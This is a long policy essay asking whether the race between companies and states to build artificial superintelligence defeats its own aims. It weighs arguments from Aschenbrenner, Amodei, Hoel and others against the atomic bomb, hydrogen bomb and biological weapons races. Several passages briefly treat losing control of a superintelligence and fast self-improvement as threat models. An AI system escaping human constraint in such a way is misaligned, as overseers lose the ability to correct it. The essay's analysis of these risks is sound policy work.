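# Does the race to build superintelligence defeat its own aims?

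## The race to superintelligence and what it would mean for it to defeat its aims

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical AI system that greatly exceeds human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks. Some of the world's largest technology companies are trying to build it, and the United States government says it intends to win the competition in AI. Critics call that competition self-defeating because they think it will leave the companies and states taking part worse off, by their own standards, than if they had held back.

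The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1997) defines it as an intellect that far surpasses the most capable people in nearly every field, from social skills and general wisdom to creative work in science. Companies and the scientific community do not qualify, because they are not intellects and one person does many things better, even though they can do things that no individual can. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". AISafety.info's *What is "superintelligence"?* points out that breadth is essential to the definition, so a chess program far better than any human player is still not a superintelligence.

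Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a lower bar than superintelligence, is an AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as a competent human, but definitions vary. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses the median person as the standard, while *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) requires an AI to match the most competent humans. By the definition in OpenAI's charter, which Business Standard quotes in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, an AGI is a highly autonomous system that does most economically valuable work better than people do.

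Racing means speeding up development, with less caution, to build superintelligence before a rival does. A company is racing when it drops a test or skips a safeguard because someone else might finish first, whereas a company that works fast because customers pay for better models is merely competing.

### Who is racing, and what they want

As of December 2026, the leading companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX, all of them American. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are among the strongest in China.

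Rendall and colleagues recount that President Donald Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and that his administration has promised to remove regulation that stands in the way. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb, to reach AGI first. It is less clear that the US government is racing to superintelligence in particular. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) observed that the dominant view in US politics was still that the country should keep a general technological lead over China, which it could do without a project to build superintelligence. Trump has since made the distinction less clear by ordering federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Rendall and colleagues do not think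 that China is yet determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, the race is for now more between companies than between the two governments.

Those racing to build superintelligence have different aims. People such as Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, emphasize national security. He expects superintelligence to give its first owner a decisive military advantage, meaning a lead large enough to overcome any rival's forces, including its nuclear deterrent. Masayoshi Son, who runs the investment group SoftBank, stated the prosperity aim in January 2025 at the launch of Stargate, an AI infrastructure venture, when he predicted that AGI and then superintelligence would bring a "golden age". Hanna and Bender (2025) quote him in *The Myth of AGI* to attack the idea. Some companies, of which Anthropic is the best known, say they compete for the sake of safety, reasoning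 that if somebody is going to build the technology, a careful developer should be at the front.

### Three things "the goal recedes" can mean

Someone who says that the goal recedes as the racers approach it could mean any of three things, and evidence for one usually doesn't support the others.

The delay claim is that the race makes the capability itself arrive later than it otherwise would. Testing this requires a comparison with a world without the race, which a missed forecast does not supply. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind put human-level AGI five to ten years away (Fortune, 2026). If it has not arrived by the end of 2036, that will show that AGI was hard to build, but not whether racing slowed it. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, made a more relevant claim in the same report. He said that training large language models would never lead to human-level intelligence.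 If so, a race that spends its money on them is a detour, and the delay would be due to the race. His claim looks weaker now that systems built on such models have proved open conjectures in mathematics.

The lost-prize claim is that superintelligence arrives but the racer loses what it wanted it for. Katzke and Futerman describe three barriers a state would have to get past. A rival might go to war to stop the project. The state might lose control of the system, so that people could no longer meaningfully constrain what it does. And if control held, the few people who had it might gain so much power at home that the democracy they set out to protect would not survive. Rendall and colleagues add that the other side might simply build superintelligence first.

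The moving-label claim is that the standard for "superintelligence", or for intelligence at all, keeps shifting, so no achievement ever counts as reaching it. This is partly a dispute about words, and we can settle most of it here.

### The moving standard

AI researchers have long complained that whatever a machine learns to do stops counting as intelligence. After IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, critics said it had won by brute force. Changing the standard in this way was partly fair, because people had taken skill at chess as a sign of broad ability, and Deep Blue's win showed that it wasn't.

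Musser notes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the field used to redraw the line between human and machine after every advance, whereas the leading companies now try to erase it. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Asked whether that was a formal declaration, he described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept", which Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took as a sign that the word had become marketing. Days earlier the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly used nearly that phrase, according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. "Superintelligence" is starting to be used more loosely as well. Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’* reports that Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg adopted the government's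 new term on their autumn earnings calls, while the heads of Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet went on saying "AI".

Part of the disagreement over whether AGI has arrived comes from the term covering two separate scales, generality and level of skill. Musser reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, considers the two independent, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. People who care about generality can therefore date AGI to several years ago, and people who care about skill can say it has not arrived, even if they agree on what every system does.

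OpenAI and Microsoft tied financial terms to the achievement of AGI, then dropped the condition. Their 2023 agreement reportedly counted AGI as achieved once OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits, a definition that Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* ridicules as a category mistake. 虎嗅网's *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026), an essay on a Chinese technology site, describes later versions of the agreement. In October 2025 the companies agreed that OpenAI would pay Microsoft from its revenue until an independent panel of experts confirmed an announcement of AGI. Six months later they switched to fixed dates, with the payments running to 2030 and Microsoft's licence to 2032, regardless of any decision about AGI.

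A definition can also shift because people change. Genewein and colleagues point out that better tools and textbooks make humans more capable, so any standard set relative to human performance rises over time. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by first building one and then asking it. To prevent this, they fix the human side of the comparison. A superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and it must do so perhaps ten times faster. Nobody could run that test literally, but it sets a fixed standard, which is enough to answer the claim that the label keeps moving.

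### Does intelligence have an endpoint?

Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist and writer, takes the worry further and argues that the race has no finish line. His 2017 essay, since updated on his site, The Intrinsic Perspective, starts from the "No Free Lunch" theorems of the 1990s. These prove that if every possible problem counts equally, an algorithm that does better than others on one class of problems must do worse on another. Hoel knows that real problems are not equally likely, so he relies on a looser principle that he takes to hold across evolution, learning and engineering, which is that getting better at some things means getting worse at others. He thinks one could define an organism fitter than every existing species in that species' own habitat, tougher than a tardigrade and a better hunter than a pack of orcas, but that nobody could construct it, and he thinks the same of superintelligence.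 In his view, intelligence resembles fitness in having no maximum, and the future holds a "tangled bank" of specialised machines, each adapted to its niche.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, gives a modern form of the argument. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that humans are specialists too, but fail to notice because they cannot see their own blind spots. They say Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it. They also argue that if a system divides finite energy among more and more tasks, the energy available for each approaches zero. When LeCun put forward an earlier version of this view, Hassabis replied that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence", as The Decoder reported. Hassabis argued that brains can in principle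 learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains never have enough of these.

The theorem itself gives Hoel little support, as Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) show in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. In the version for yes-or-no questions, every learner averages 50% accuracy on examples it has not seen, provided that every possible set of answers is equally likely. But nearly all of those sets are noise, which has high Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that even the shortest program that produces the data is long. At most one in 512 random strings has a program ten or more bits shorter than the string itself. Real data, by contrast, compress well and share much of their structure across subjects. The researchers rearranged tables on advertising clicks and airline delays into images, fed them to networks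 designed for vision, and could still prove that the networks would do well on new cases. One system can therefore be good at many of the problems that people actually have.

There is also a formal sense in which intelligence does have an endpoint. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed scoring an agent π by

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ, V is how well the agent does in each, and the weight 2^(−K(μ)) favours simple environments. Genewein and colleagues use this score as background for their definitions. A theoretical agent called AIXI maximises it. No computer can run AIXI, but more and more capable systems can approach it from below. On a particular benchmark a specialised algorithm may still beat it. So Hoel is right that no system will be best at everything, and it does not follow that no system can be far better than people at nearly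 everything people do.

His critics focus on that gap. A reader who replied under his essay compared the argument to saying that no superhumanly fast machine can exist because speed has a limit, but machines can be very fast while staying well below that limit, the speed of light. The essay *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* examines what holds human brains back. Much of it is biological, including energy, heat, the width of the birth canal, and neurons already close to the size at which they misfire at random. A machine need not make the same trade-offs. Among people, different mental abilities also mostly rise and fall together, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each comes at the expense of the others. Hoel has since conceded some ground and now expects human-level general AI within his lifetime, but he still holds that true superintelligence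 is impossible.

He has a fallback argument in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*. Even a machine a hundred times smarter than people at everything they do would lose at chess to a mediocre player if it had only a king and pawns, and he argues that a lone machine facing all of humanity is in the same position. That may be true, but a government that won the race would have its army, its economy and its allies as well as the machine.

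The label matters very little to a racer. A state worried about its nuclear deterrent wants to know if a rival's AI could find its submarines, regardless of whether that AI is a single system or a collection of specialized ones. Goldfeder and colleagues reject the word "general", but the target they propose in place of AGI, an AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, would satisfy nearly everyone now racing. But the shifting label makes the race harder to stop. A treaty that bans "superintelligence" without naming capabilities invites disputes about what it covers, and racers who cannot agree on what counts as superintelligence have no obvious point at which to stop.

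### Dangerous or self-defeating

The delay and lost-prize claims remain, and a list of risks is not enough to support either. Racing is self-defeating only if it leaves the racer worse off, judged by its own aims, than some alternative it could actually choose. Many dangerous choices are not self-defeating, because every other choice may be worse.

Suppose, for illustration, that a government wants only to stay secure and independent. It puts its chances at 70% if it races, 50% if a rival races unopposed, and 90% if both hold back under an agreement that each can check. Whether racing is self-defeating depends on the probability p that an attempt at mutual restraint would succeed. Attempting restraint gives the government a chance of 0.9p + 0.5(1 − p), which beats 70% only if p is above 50%. If the government could catch a cheating rival early and start racing late, with a 65% chance of staying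 secure and independent, p would only need to be above 20%. So if p is between 20% and 50%, racing is self-defeating in the second case but not in the first, although it carries the same 30% chance of disaster in both.

Katzke and Futerman call their argument an internal critique. They grant the advocates of racing that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states are well informed and put survival first, then argue from those premises that cooperation serves such states better. States also have alternatives to racing besides agreement with rivals. A state could keep a general lead in technology without a superintelligence project, or invest more in safety on its own, as Rendall and colleagues recommend alongside cooperation.

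The race can also defeat one racer's aims while serving another's. For example, a company may make the profit it wanted from a race that leaves its government less secure. And a race can be bad for everyone in it even if no racer makes a mistake. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to a race. A side that stops alone only makes itself worse off. In this situation, racing defeats its own purpose only if the two sides can make a binding agreement not to race.

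## The case for racing and what past weapons races say about it

Most people who want to race to superintelligence accept that racing is dangerous, but they think holding back is more dangerous because someone else would go ahead. If they are right, a country that stops alone puts itself at its rival's mercy, and racing is dangerous but not self-defeating.

### The argument from necessity

Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the fullest version of the case for racing in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He reasons that superintelligence gives decisive power to whoever has it, that someone will build it, and that a less careful or less free builder would be worse. He concludes that the more responsible side must build it first, by a good margin.

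Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 to show how much power a technological lead can bring. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in numbers. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in technologies such as guided munitions, sensors and early stealth aircraft. He expects superintelligence to do the work of billions of scientists and engineers, and to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade. A lead of one to three years could then be as decisive as the coalition's was.

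Nuclear weapons would normally protect the weaker side. Aschenbrenner thinks they would fail against a rival with superintelligence, because better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage them, and automated factories could build thousands of interceptors for each missile. The political scientist James Fearon disagrees in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), published by the research organisation RAND. He points out that a defender can use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and find other ways to deliver them, and that no attacker could test a disarming strike before relying on it. If Fearon is right, a lead is worth much less than Aschenbrenner thinks, though it may still be worth having.

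The next step in the argument is that someone will build superintelligence regardless. When Aschenbrenner wrote, he thought Chinese models were at best level with those of second-tier American laboratories, but that China had a clear way to catch up. It could already make chips of the same generation as Nvidia's A100, at perhaps two to three times the cost for the same performance, and in a decade it had built about as much generating capacity as the United States has in total. He also thought American companies guarded their secrets so poorly that China could steal their algorithms, or even a finished model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. These points don't prove that China intends to race, but they do show that the United States would be unwise to count on China staying out.

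Aschenbrenner argues that a less free builder would be worse because its regime might never end. Dictators have always had to fear coups and popular revolts, but a ruler with robot soldiers programmed to obey, and AI that checks every citizen for disloyalty, would have much less to fear. A separate worry is that a less careful builder could win the race. Aschenbrenner expects an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid progress that feeds on itself because AI does the research that improves AI, and a state that skipped precautions could get through it faster.

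Aschenbrenner wants the United States to have a large lead partly so that it has time to slow down, a reason that people who repeat his argument often leave out. A two-year lead would let it stop for six months during an intelligence explosion to make sure its systems were safe. He thinks it would almost certainly rush ahead if its lead were only two months, and that even a narrow win would probably be pyrrhic. Under his plan, once the United States was clearly going to win, it would promise China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting rules on safety and nonproliferation.

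*Situational Awareness* argues for being far ahead and treats a close race as one of the worst ways to reach superintelligence. Its policy makes sense only if the United States can gain a large lead. Its reasons for taking China seriously are also reasons to doubt that the United States can do so, unless much better security at the laboratories would be enough to keep China behind.

He dismisses a treaty because he thinks a state would gain too much by cheating. Under the arms control of the 1980s, both superpowers kept thousands of warheads, so neither could win by secretly building more. But if a few months' lead in superintelligence is decisive, a state can win outright by breaking a ban, and each side will expect the other to try. This is a good argument against an agreement that nobody can check, but a weaker one against an agreement that would expose a secret project well before it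 succeeded.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a similar "entente strategy" in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for advanced AI, scale up quickly, and deny its adversaries chips and the equipment to make them. It would use AI to become militarily superior while offering the benefits to any country that supported it, until even its worst adversaries were better off accepting the offer than competing. Amodei sees no strong reason to think that AI inherently favours democracy, so he wants democracies to have the upper hand when it arrives. The physicist Max Tegmark replied in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the strategy is against US national security interests, whatever one's ethics or geopolitical preferences.

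Amodei compares the offer to "Atoms for Peace", the programme under which President Eisenhower shared civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s. That history should make him cautious, because India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied and that used American heavy water. Sharing the benefits of a general-purpose technology while withholding its military uses is likely to be even harder.

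Anthropic made a narrower claim in *When AI builds itself* in June 2026. The company accepts that an effective slowdown would probably be good for the world, but warns that one which "simply lets the least cautious actors catch up" could leave everyone less safe. It thinks a pause by a single laboratory would mostly change who is in front, and expects that it would slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. This justifies refusing to stop alone but not speeding up, since a company could keep level with its rivals without trying to pull away from them.

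Whether the responsible side should race depends on how the other side will respond as well as how reckless it is. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a careful developer has a 10% chance of losing control of its superintelligence and a careless one has a 30% chance. If the careful developer takes its time, it has a 40% chance of finishing first, and the overall risk is 22%. If it hurries, its chance of finishing first rises to 70% and its own risk rises to 15%, and the overall risk falls to 19.5%. But if the careless developer responds by hurrying too, and its risk rises to 40%, the overall risk is 22.5%, slightly higher than if the careful developer had taken its time.

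A Bloomberg Opinion column that Mint carried in September 2026 called Anthropic's reasoning circular and argued that, by this logic, nothing could make the company stop. That is a little unfair, because Anthropic has named a condition under which it expects it would stop. But the condition concerns what others do, and no discovery about how dangerous Anthropic's own systems are would meet it.

### The argument in Washington

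The best-known official call for a race is still the *2024 Report to Congress* by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, published in November 2024. The first of its 32 recommendations was a Manhattan Project-style programme to build AGI. All 12 commissioners voted to approve the report. They wanted Congress to fund multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and the Pentagon to give the project a "DX" rating, which obliges suppliers to fill its orders before others. The commissioners described AGI as a system that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. That is closer to superintelligence than to what most researchers mean by AGI, so they were in effect recommending a race to superintelligence.

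The Trump administration has adopted the language of the race, though not that project. Its AI policy, published in July 2025, is titled *Winning the Race*. Two months earlier, Vice President JD Vance made almost the whole necessity argument when he told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that if America paused and China did not, Americans might end up under the power of Chinese AI. *Let's compete with China on AI social impact* (Elgan, 2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying in September 2026 that if China pulled ahead in AI, "nothing else matters". It also quotes Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, saying that the country's prosperity and safety depend on winning, so the view has support in both parties.

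The same month, President Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and that only China was happy about what he called a conspiracy against AI and data centers (TechRadar, *'Whoever wins AI, wins!' Trump warns 'traitors and leakers' to 'beware'*). In early October he announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal efforts and keep America in the lead (Hindustan Times, *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*). He also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

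These statements differ from the strongest argument for racing. Aschenbrenner wants America to have a lead so that it can use some of it for caution, whereas Trump treats calls for caution as help for China. The administration has promoted safety by getting leading companies to promise that independent auditors would check whether their systems behave as intended. But it has not said how far ahead the United States would need to be to slow down, and without such a threshold the lead cannot serve Aschenbrenner's purpose.

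### Does it matter who arrives first?

The main objection is that AI may not be the kind of technology that anyone wins. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of electricity in *Most Technologies Aren't Races*. If Thomas Edison won that race, he got rich, but his country did not come to rule the world, and every developed country now has electricity. The same is true of cars and computers. Many people improved them over decades, and those who adopted them well gained as much as those who came first. Toyota, for example, matters as much today as the companies that Karl Benz and Henry Ford founded.

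Alexander thinks we remember the race for nuclear weapons because a country either had them or did not, whereas a country slightly behind on stealth bombers just has slightly worse bombers. He expects AI to resemble the bombers, unless there is an intelligence explosion so fast that a country six months behind could fall centuries behind overnight. In that case the race would be real, but the winner would have no chance to correct its system between one level of capability and the next, and would almost certainly lose control of it. People who invoke the race to dismiss worries about safety are therefore being inconsistent, because a delay does little harm if AI is an ordinary technology, and safety is the most important thing to get right if there is an intelligence explosion.

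Alexander even doubts that it matters much who wins a race that ends well. He argues that a ruler with unlimited wealth and no possible rebels would have little reason to put anyone in a camp. This is the weakest part of his case, because ideology has led governments to persecute people who posed no threat. He also admits that his argument depends on the winner not being a sadist.

His dilemma also omits the possibility of moderate acceleration. If AI sped up military research tenfold, roughly a century of progress in a decade, a two-year lead would be worth 20 years of ordinary progress. That is about the lead the coalition had over Iraq, and it wouldn't require the world to be transformed overnight. A two-month lead would be worth less than two years of ordinary progress, comparable to the slightly worse bomber in Alexander's example. So under moderate acceleration, a large lead could be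 decisive, while a small one would hardly matter. Armies would also have to build and deploy what the AI had invented, which would shrink the advantage.

A lead is also hard to keep because advances spread to rivals. Elgan lists ways American advances reach China, including open models, gray-market access, recruitment, theft, and distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Rendall and colleagues mention analysts who expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. If they are right, the country that races bears the burden of moving fast while its rival gets much of the benefit.

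Alexander wrote before GPT-5 existed, and he was sceptical of an intelligence explosion because computing power so often limits progress. Later evidence counts against his view. Anthropic gives each of its new models some code that trains a small AI and asks the model to make the code run faster. In May 2025 its best model achieved a threefold speedup on average. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. AI is now plainly helping to build better AI, but Anthropic also reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck. It thinks the most likely path is that gains will compound while people still choose the direction. That is the middle case, in which the size of the lead matters more than who reaches a threshold first.

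### Is a slow approach more dangerous?

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, defends speed for a different reason. In her chapter of the RAND collection, she argues that the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when everyone knows something is coming but not how close anyone else is. She starts from the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind. The dilemma is worst when a state cannot tell what its rival has or intends. Missiles can be seen and counted, but AI progress is hidden in code, data and private computing clusters. The longer this period lasts, the more chances a government has to misjudge its rival and act on the mistake. Her example is the early nuclear age, from 1945 to 1962, with its crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

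She also expects AGI to help, as a forecasting system that could show leaders how a blockade or sanctions would look to the other side. Rivals would not have to share their models, only some methods for testing scenarios. Even partial agreement about the likely consequences could prevent a war that neither side wanted.

Kreps's argument depends on openness as much as on speed. She assumes that governments can roughly judge each other's progress from published test results, computing power and energy use. She admits that a state may put itself at a disadvantage if it is open while its rival is secretive, and that China might prefer secrecy. The editors of the collection observe that much depends on whether competition makes openness less likely. It probably does, since a government that believes a few months could be decisive has a strong reason to hide its progress.

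The nuclear example is a better argument for inspection than for speed. Both superpowers had hydrogen bombs by the mid-1950s, but the crises over Berlin and Cuba still followed in the early 1960s. Many Americans in the late 1950s also feared a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. That fear lasted until 1961, when satellite photographs showed that the Soviets had only a handful of long-range missiles. The arrival of AGI might also leave rivals uncertain, as each side would then start to wonder how close the other was to superintelligence.

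Kreps was writing about full AGI some 15 to 30 years away. Over such a period, hurrying could remove many years of dangerous uncertainty. If AGI is only a few years off, as many developers now think, hurrying would remove much less uncertainty while sacrificing just as much caution.

### The German bomb

The necessity argument assumes that a rival is really racing. This is worth checking because American companies have had much to gain from saying so. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the story back to 2017, when China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators, who were considering tighter rules for his company, that restrictions could put America behind its Chinese competitors. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI had promoted a larger role for AI in the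 military, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America must win "the AI War". This doesn't make the claim false, but the most famous weapons race in history began with a mistaken belief about a rival.

Two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. On 2 August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Franklin Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. The fear of a German bomb was reasonable. Germany had Werner Heisenberg, one of the greatest living physicists, and its army began a uranium project that September.

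Early in 1942 the German army concluded that an atomic bomb would come too late to affect the war, and it gave up control of the research. In June Heisenberg briefed Albert Speer, the armaments minister, who wrote in his memoirs that he had been surprised at how little the physicists asked for. The Germans carried on with modest experiments towards a reactor. The US Army set up the Manhattan Project, which cost about $2 billion, in August 1942, so the American effort became a crash programme only after the German one had shrunk.

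American officials did not learn this for more than two years. In November 1944 Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of a mission that followed the Allied armies through Europe, found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb. Work at the Los Alamos laboratory went on. By then the project had a budget and momentum, and the United States was still fighting Japan. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had joined because he feared a German bomb, left around the end of the year. He is usually described as the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds.

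The Americans had good reason to race. They could not have known in 1942 what they knew in 1944, and a world in which only Hitler had the bomb would have been far worse than a wasted $2 billion. The lesson is that a race started out of fear of a rival needs a way to find out whether the fear is still justified, and someone with the authority to stop when it isn't. The Manhattan Project got a way to check only late in the race, and never had anyone with that authority.

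The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it could not turn that lead into an agreement to control them. In June 1946 it proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under an international authority and required America to give up its own bombs once controls were in place. The Soviet Union refused. In 1948 it blockaded West Berlin, although it had no bomb of its own, and on 29 August 1949 it tested one based on an American design that the physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed to it. Aschenbrenner says that America used its nuclear lead to build the nonproliferation regime, and he hopes to do the same with superintelligence. But the Nonproliferation Treaty opened for signature only in 1968, when the Soviet Union had thousands of warheads and helped to write the text. Aschenbrenner could answer that America had few bombs during its monopoly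 and that superintelligence would give its owner a far greater advantage. That may be true, but then the nuclear case is not evidence that his plan works.

The comparison has limits. Nobody in 1942 could make money from an atomic bomb, so without the fear of Germany there would have been no race. AI companies have customers, and most of them would carry on even if the Chinese government announced that it had lost interest. Physicists could also work out some of the worst dangers beforehand. When Edward Teller raised the possibility in 1942 that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, Hans Bethe showed from known physics that it almost certainly would not. Nobody can yet do a similar calculation for the risk of losing control of a superintelligence.

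### The hydrogen bomb

The best evidence for the claim that restraint would only help the other side comes from the next weapon, the hydrogen bomb. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, Teller and others called for a crash programme to build this "Super", which could be a thousand times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, consulted its General Advisory Committee, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer. In the committee's report of 30 October, all eight members present advised against the programme, even though they thought it had a better than even chance of succeeding within five years.

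They differed about the reasons. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, thought the United States should never build the weapon, and hoped to set an example that would limit how destructive war could become. They did not expect an American programme to deter a Soviet one, and they thought that if the Soviets ever used such a bomb, America could retaliate about as effectively with the atomic bombs it already had. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi proposed inviting other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought that even without inspectors the United States could probably detect a test by anyone who broke the pledge.

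President Truman decided to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb on 31 January 1950, in a meeting that lasted about seven minutes. By participants' accounts, he asked whether the Russians could build one and, when his advisers said yes, replied that there was no choice. The United States exploded its first full hydrogen device on 1 November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a smaller design that used some of the same reactions in August 1953 and a full one in November 1955.

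Andrei Sakharov, who designed the 1953 device and later became a dissident, thought Truman had been right about the Soviets. He wrote in his *Memoirs* (1990) that Stalin and his circle understood what the weapon could do and that nothing would have dissuaded them from building it. He thought they would have taken American restraint for a trick or stupidity, and exploited it. The timing supports him, since he had joined a team working on the hydrogen bomb in 1948, more than a year before Truman's decision. As a junior physicist, he didn't hear what Stalin said in private, but he had no motive to flatter either government.

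Even if Sakharov was right that the Soviets would not have held back, it does not follow that the United States had to race. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could safely have waited. It had a large stock of atomic bombs and was improving them quickly. In November 1952 it tested one of 500 kilotons, somewhat more powerful than the device the Soviets tested the following August. York thought that if a Soviet test had shown that restraint had failed, the United States could have built its own hydrogen bomb before the Soviet lead mattered.

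York's point can matter more than Sakharov's. Suppose the government in the earlier example, which has a 70% chance of staying secure if it races, would still have a 69% chance if it waited and caught its rival cheating. Restraint would then be worth trying even if the chance that the rival would also hold back were only about one in 20. By Sakharov's account that chance was close to zero in 1949, so trying restraint would have gained nothing, but by York's account it would have lost very little. The odds could also have changed. In 1952 Vannevar Bush, who had directed American science during the war, urged the US government to postpone its first hydrogen bomb test and seek an agreement not to test. The government went ahead with the test, and Stalin died four months later.

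Waiting was fairly safe in 1949 for reasons that mostly don't apply to AI. Fermi and Rabi could rely on fallout to reveal a Soviet test, since American aircraft had detected fallout from the first Soviet atomic test within days. A developer can train a superintelligence without releasing anything detectable across a border, and Anthropic observes that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos. A hydrogen bomb also didn't speed up work on the next one. If an AI speeds up work on its successor, a state that starts late may fall further behind every month.

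### Biological weapons

The United States has also given up a class of weapons without asking for anything in return. On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons, ordered the destruction of the American stockpile and limited research to defence. He said such weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences", a description that people now apply to superintelligence. His advisers also doubted that the weapons had much military use for a country with a nuclear arsenal, and worried that poorer countries would learn from American work how to build a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

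The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons, on the day it opened for signature, 10 April 1972. The treaty had no inspections. A country that suspected a breach could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Within about two years the Soviet government had set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation that hid a much larger weapons programme. Ken Alibek, its former deputy chief, described in *Biohazard* (1999) how it prepared to produce anthrax, plague and smallpox on an industrial scale. Western governments were suspicious, especially after an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in 1979, but they did not grasp the programme's size until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

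Advocates of racing can fairly cite this case. The United States held back, while the Soviet Union signed a treaty and then cheated on a huge scale, and the United States did not know the full extent of the cheating for well over a decade. The Soviets seem to have cheated partly because they did not believe the Americans had stopped, which suggests that a promise nobody can check may not reassure a rival even when it is true. Alibek recalled that he and his colleagues took the American renunciation for a fraud, much as Sakharov thought Stalin would have done. The historian Raymond Garthoff reported in 2000 that American intelligence had made this disbelief worse by using double agents to feed the Soviets false hints that the US programme continued in secret.

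Yet the side that held back came to no evident harm. The Soviet Union kept racing after its competitor had quit, and no one has identified any advantage it gained from its secret arsenal. It spent heavily on weapons it could hardly use, and a leak at a military plant caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak, which killed at least 66 of its own citizens. Judged by Soviet aims, the programme is a better example of a self-defeating race than either of the nuclear ones.

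Like biological weapons, AI is harder to police than nuclear weapons. A vaccine plant can make anthrax, and a data center that serves customers can also train a forbidden model. But the United States gave up no industry when it renounced biological weapons, and it kept a nuclear arsenal that could deter a biological attack. A state that held back from superintelligence would give up a great deal of money, and it could rely on its nuclear weapons only if Fearon is right that they would still deter. If Aschenbrenner is right that a superintelligence could find nuclear-armed submarines, a state that learned too late that its rival had cheated would have no deterrent left.

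## Goals that are lost when pursued directly, and whether superintelligence is one

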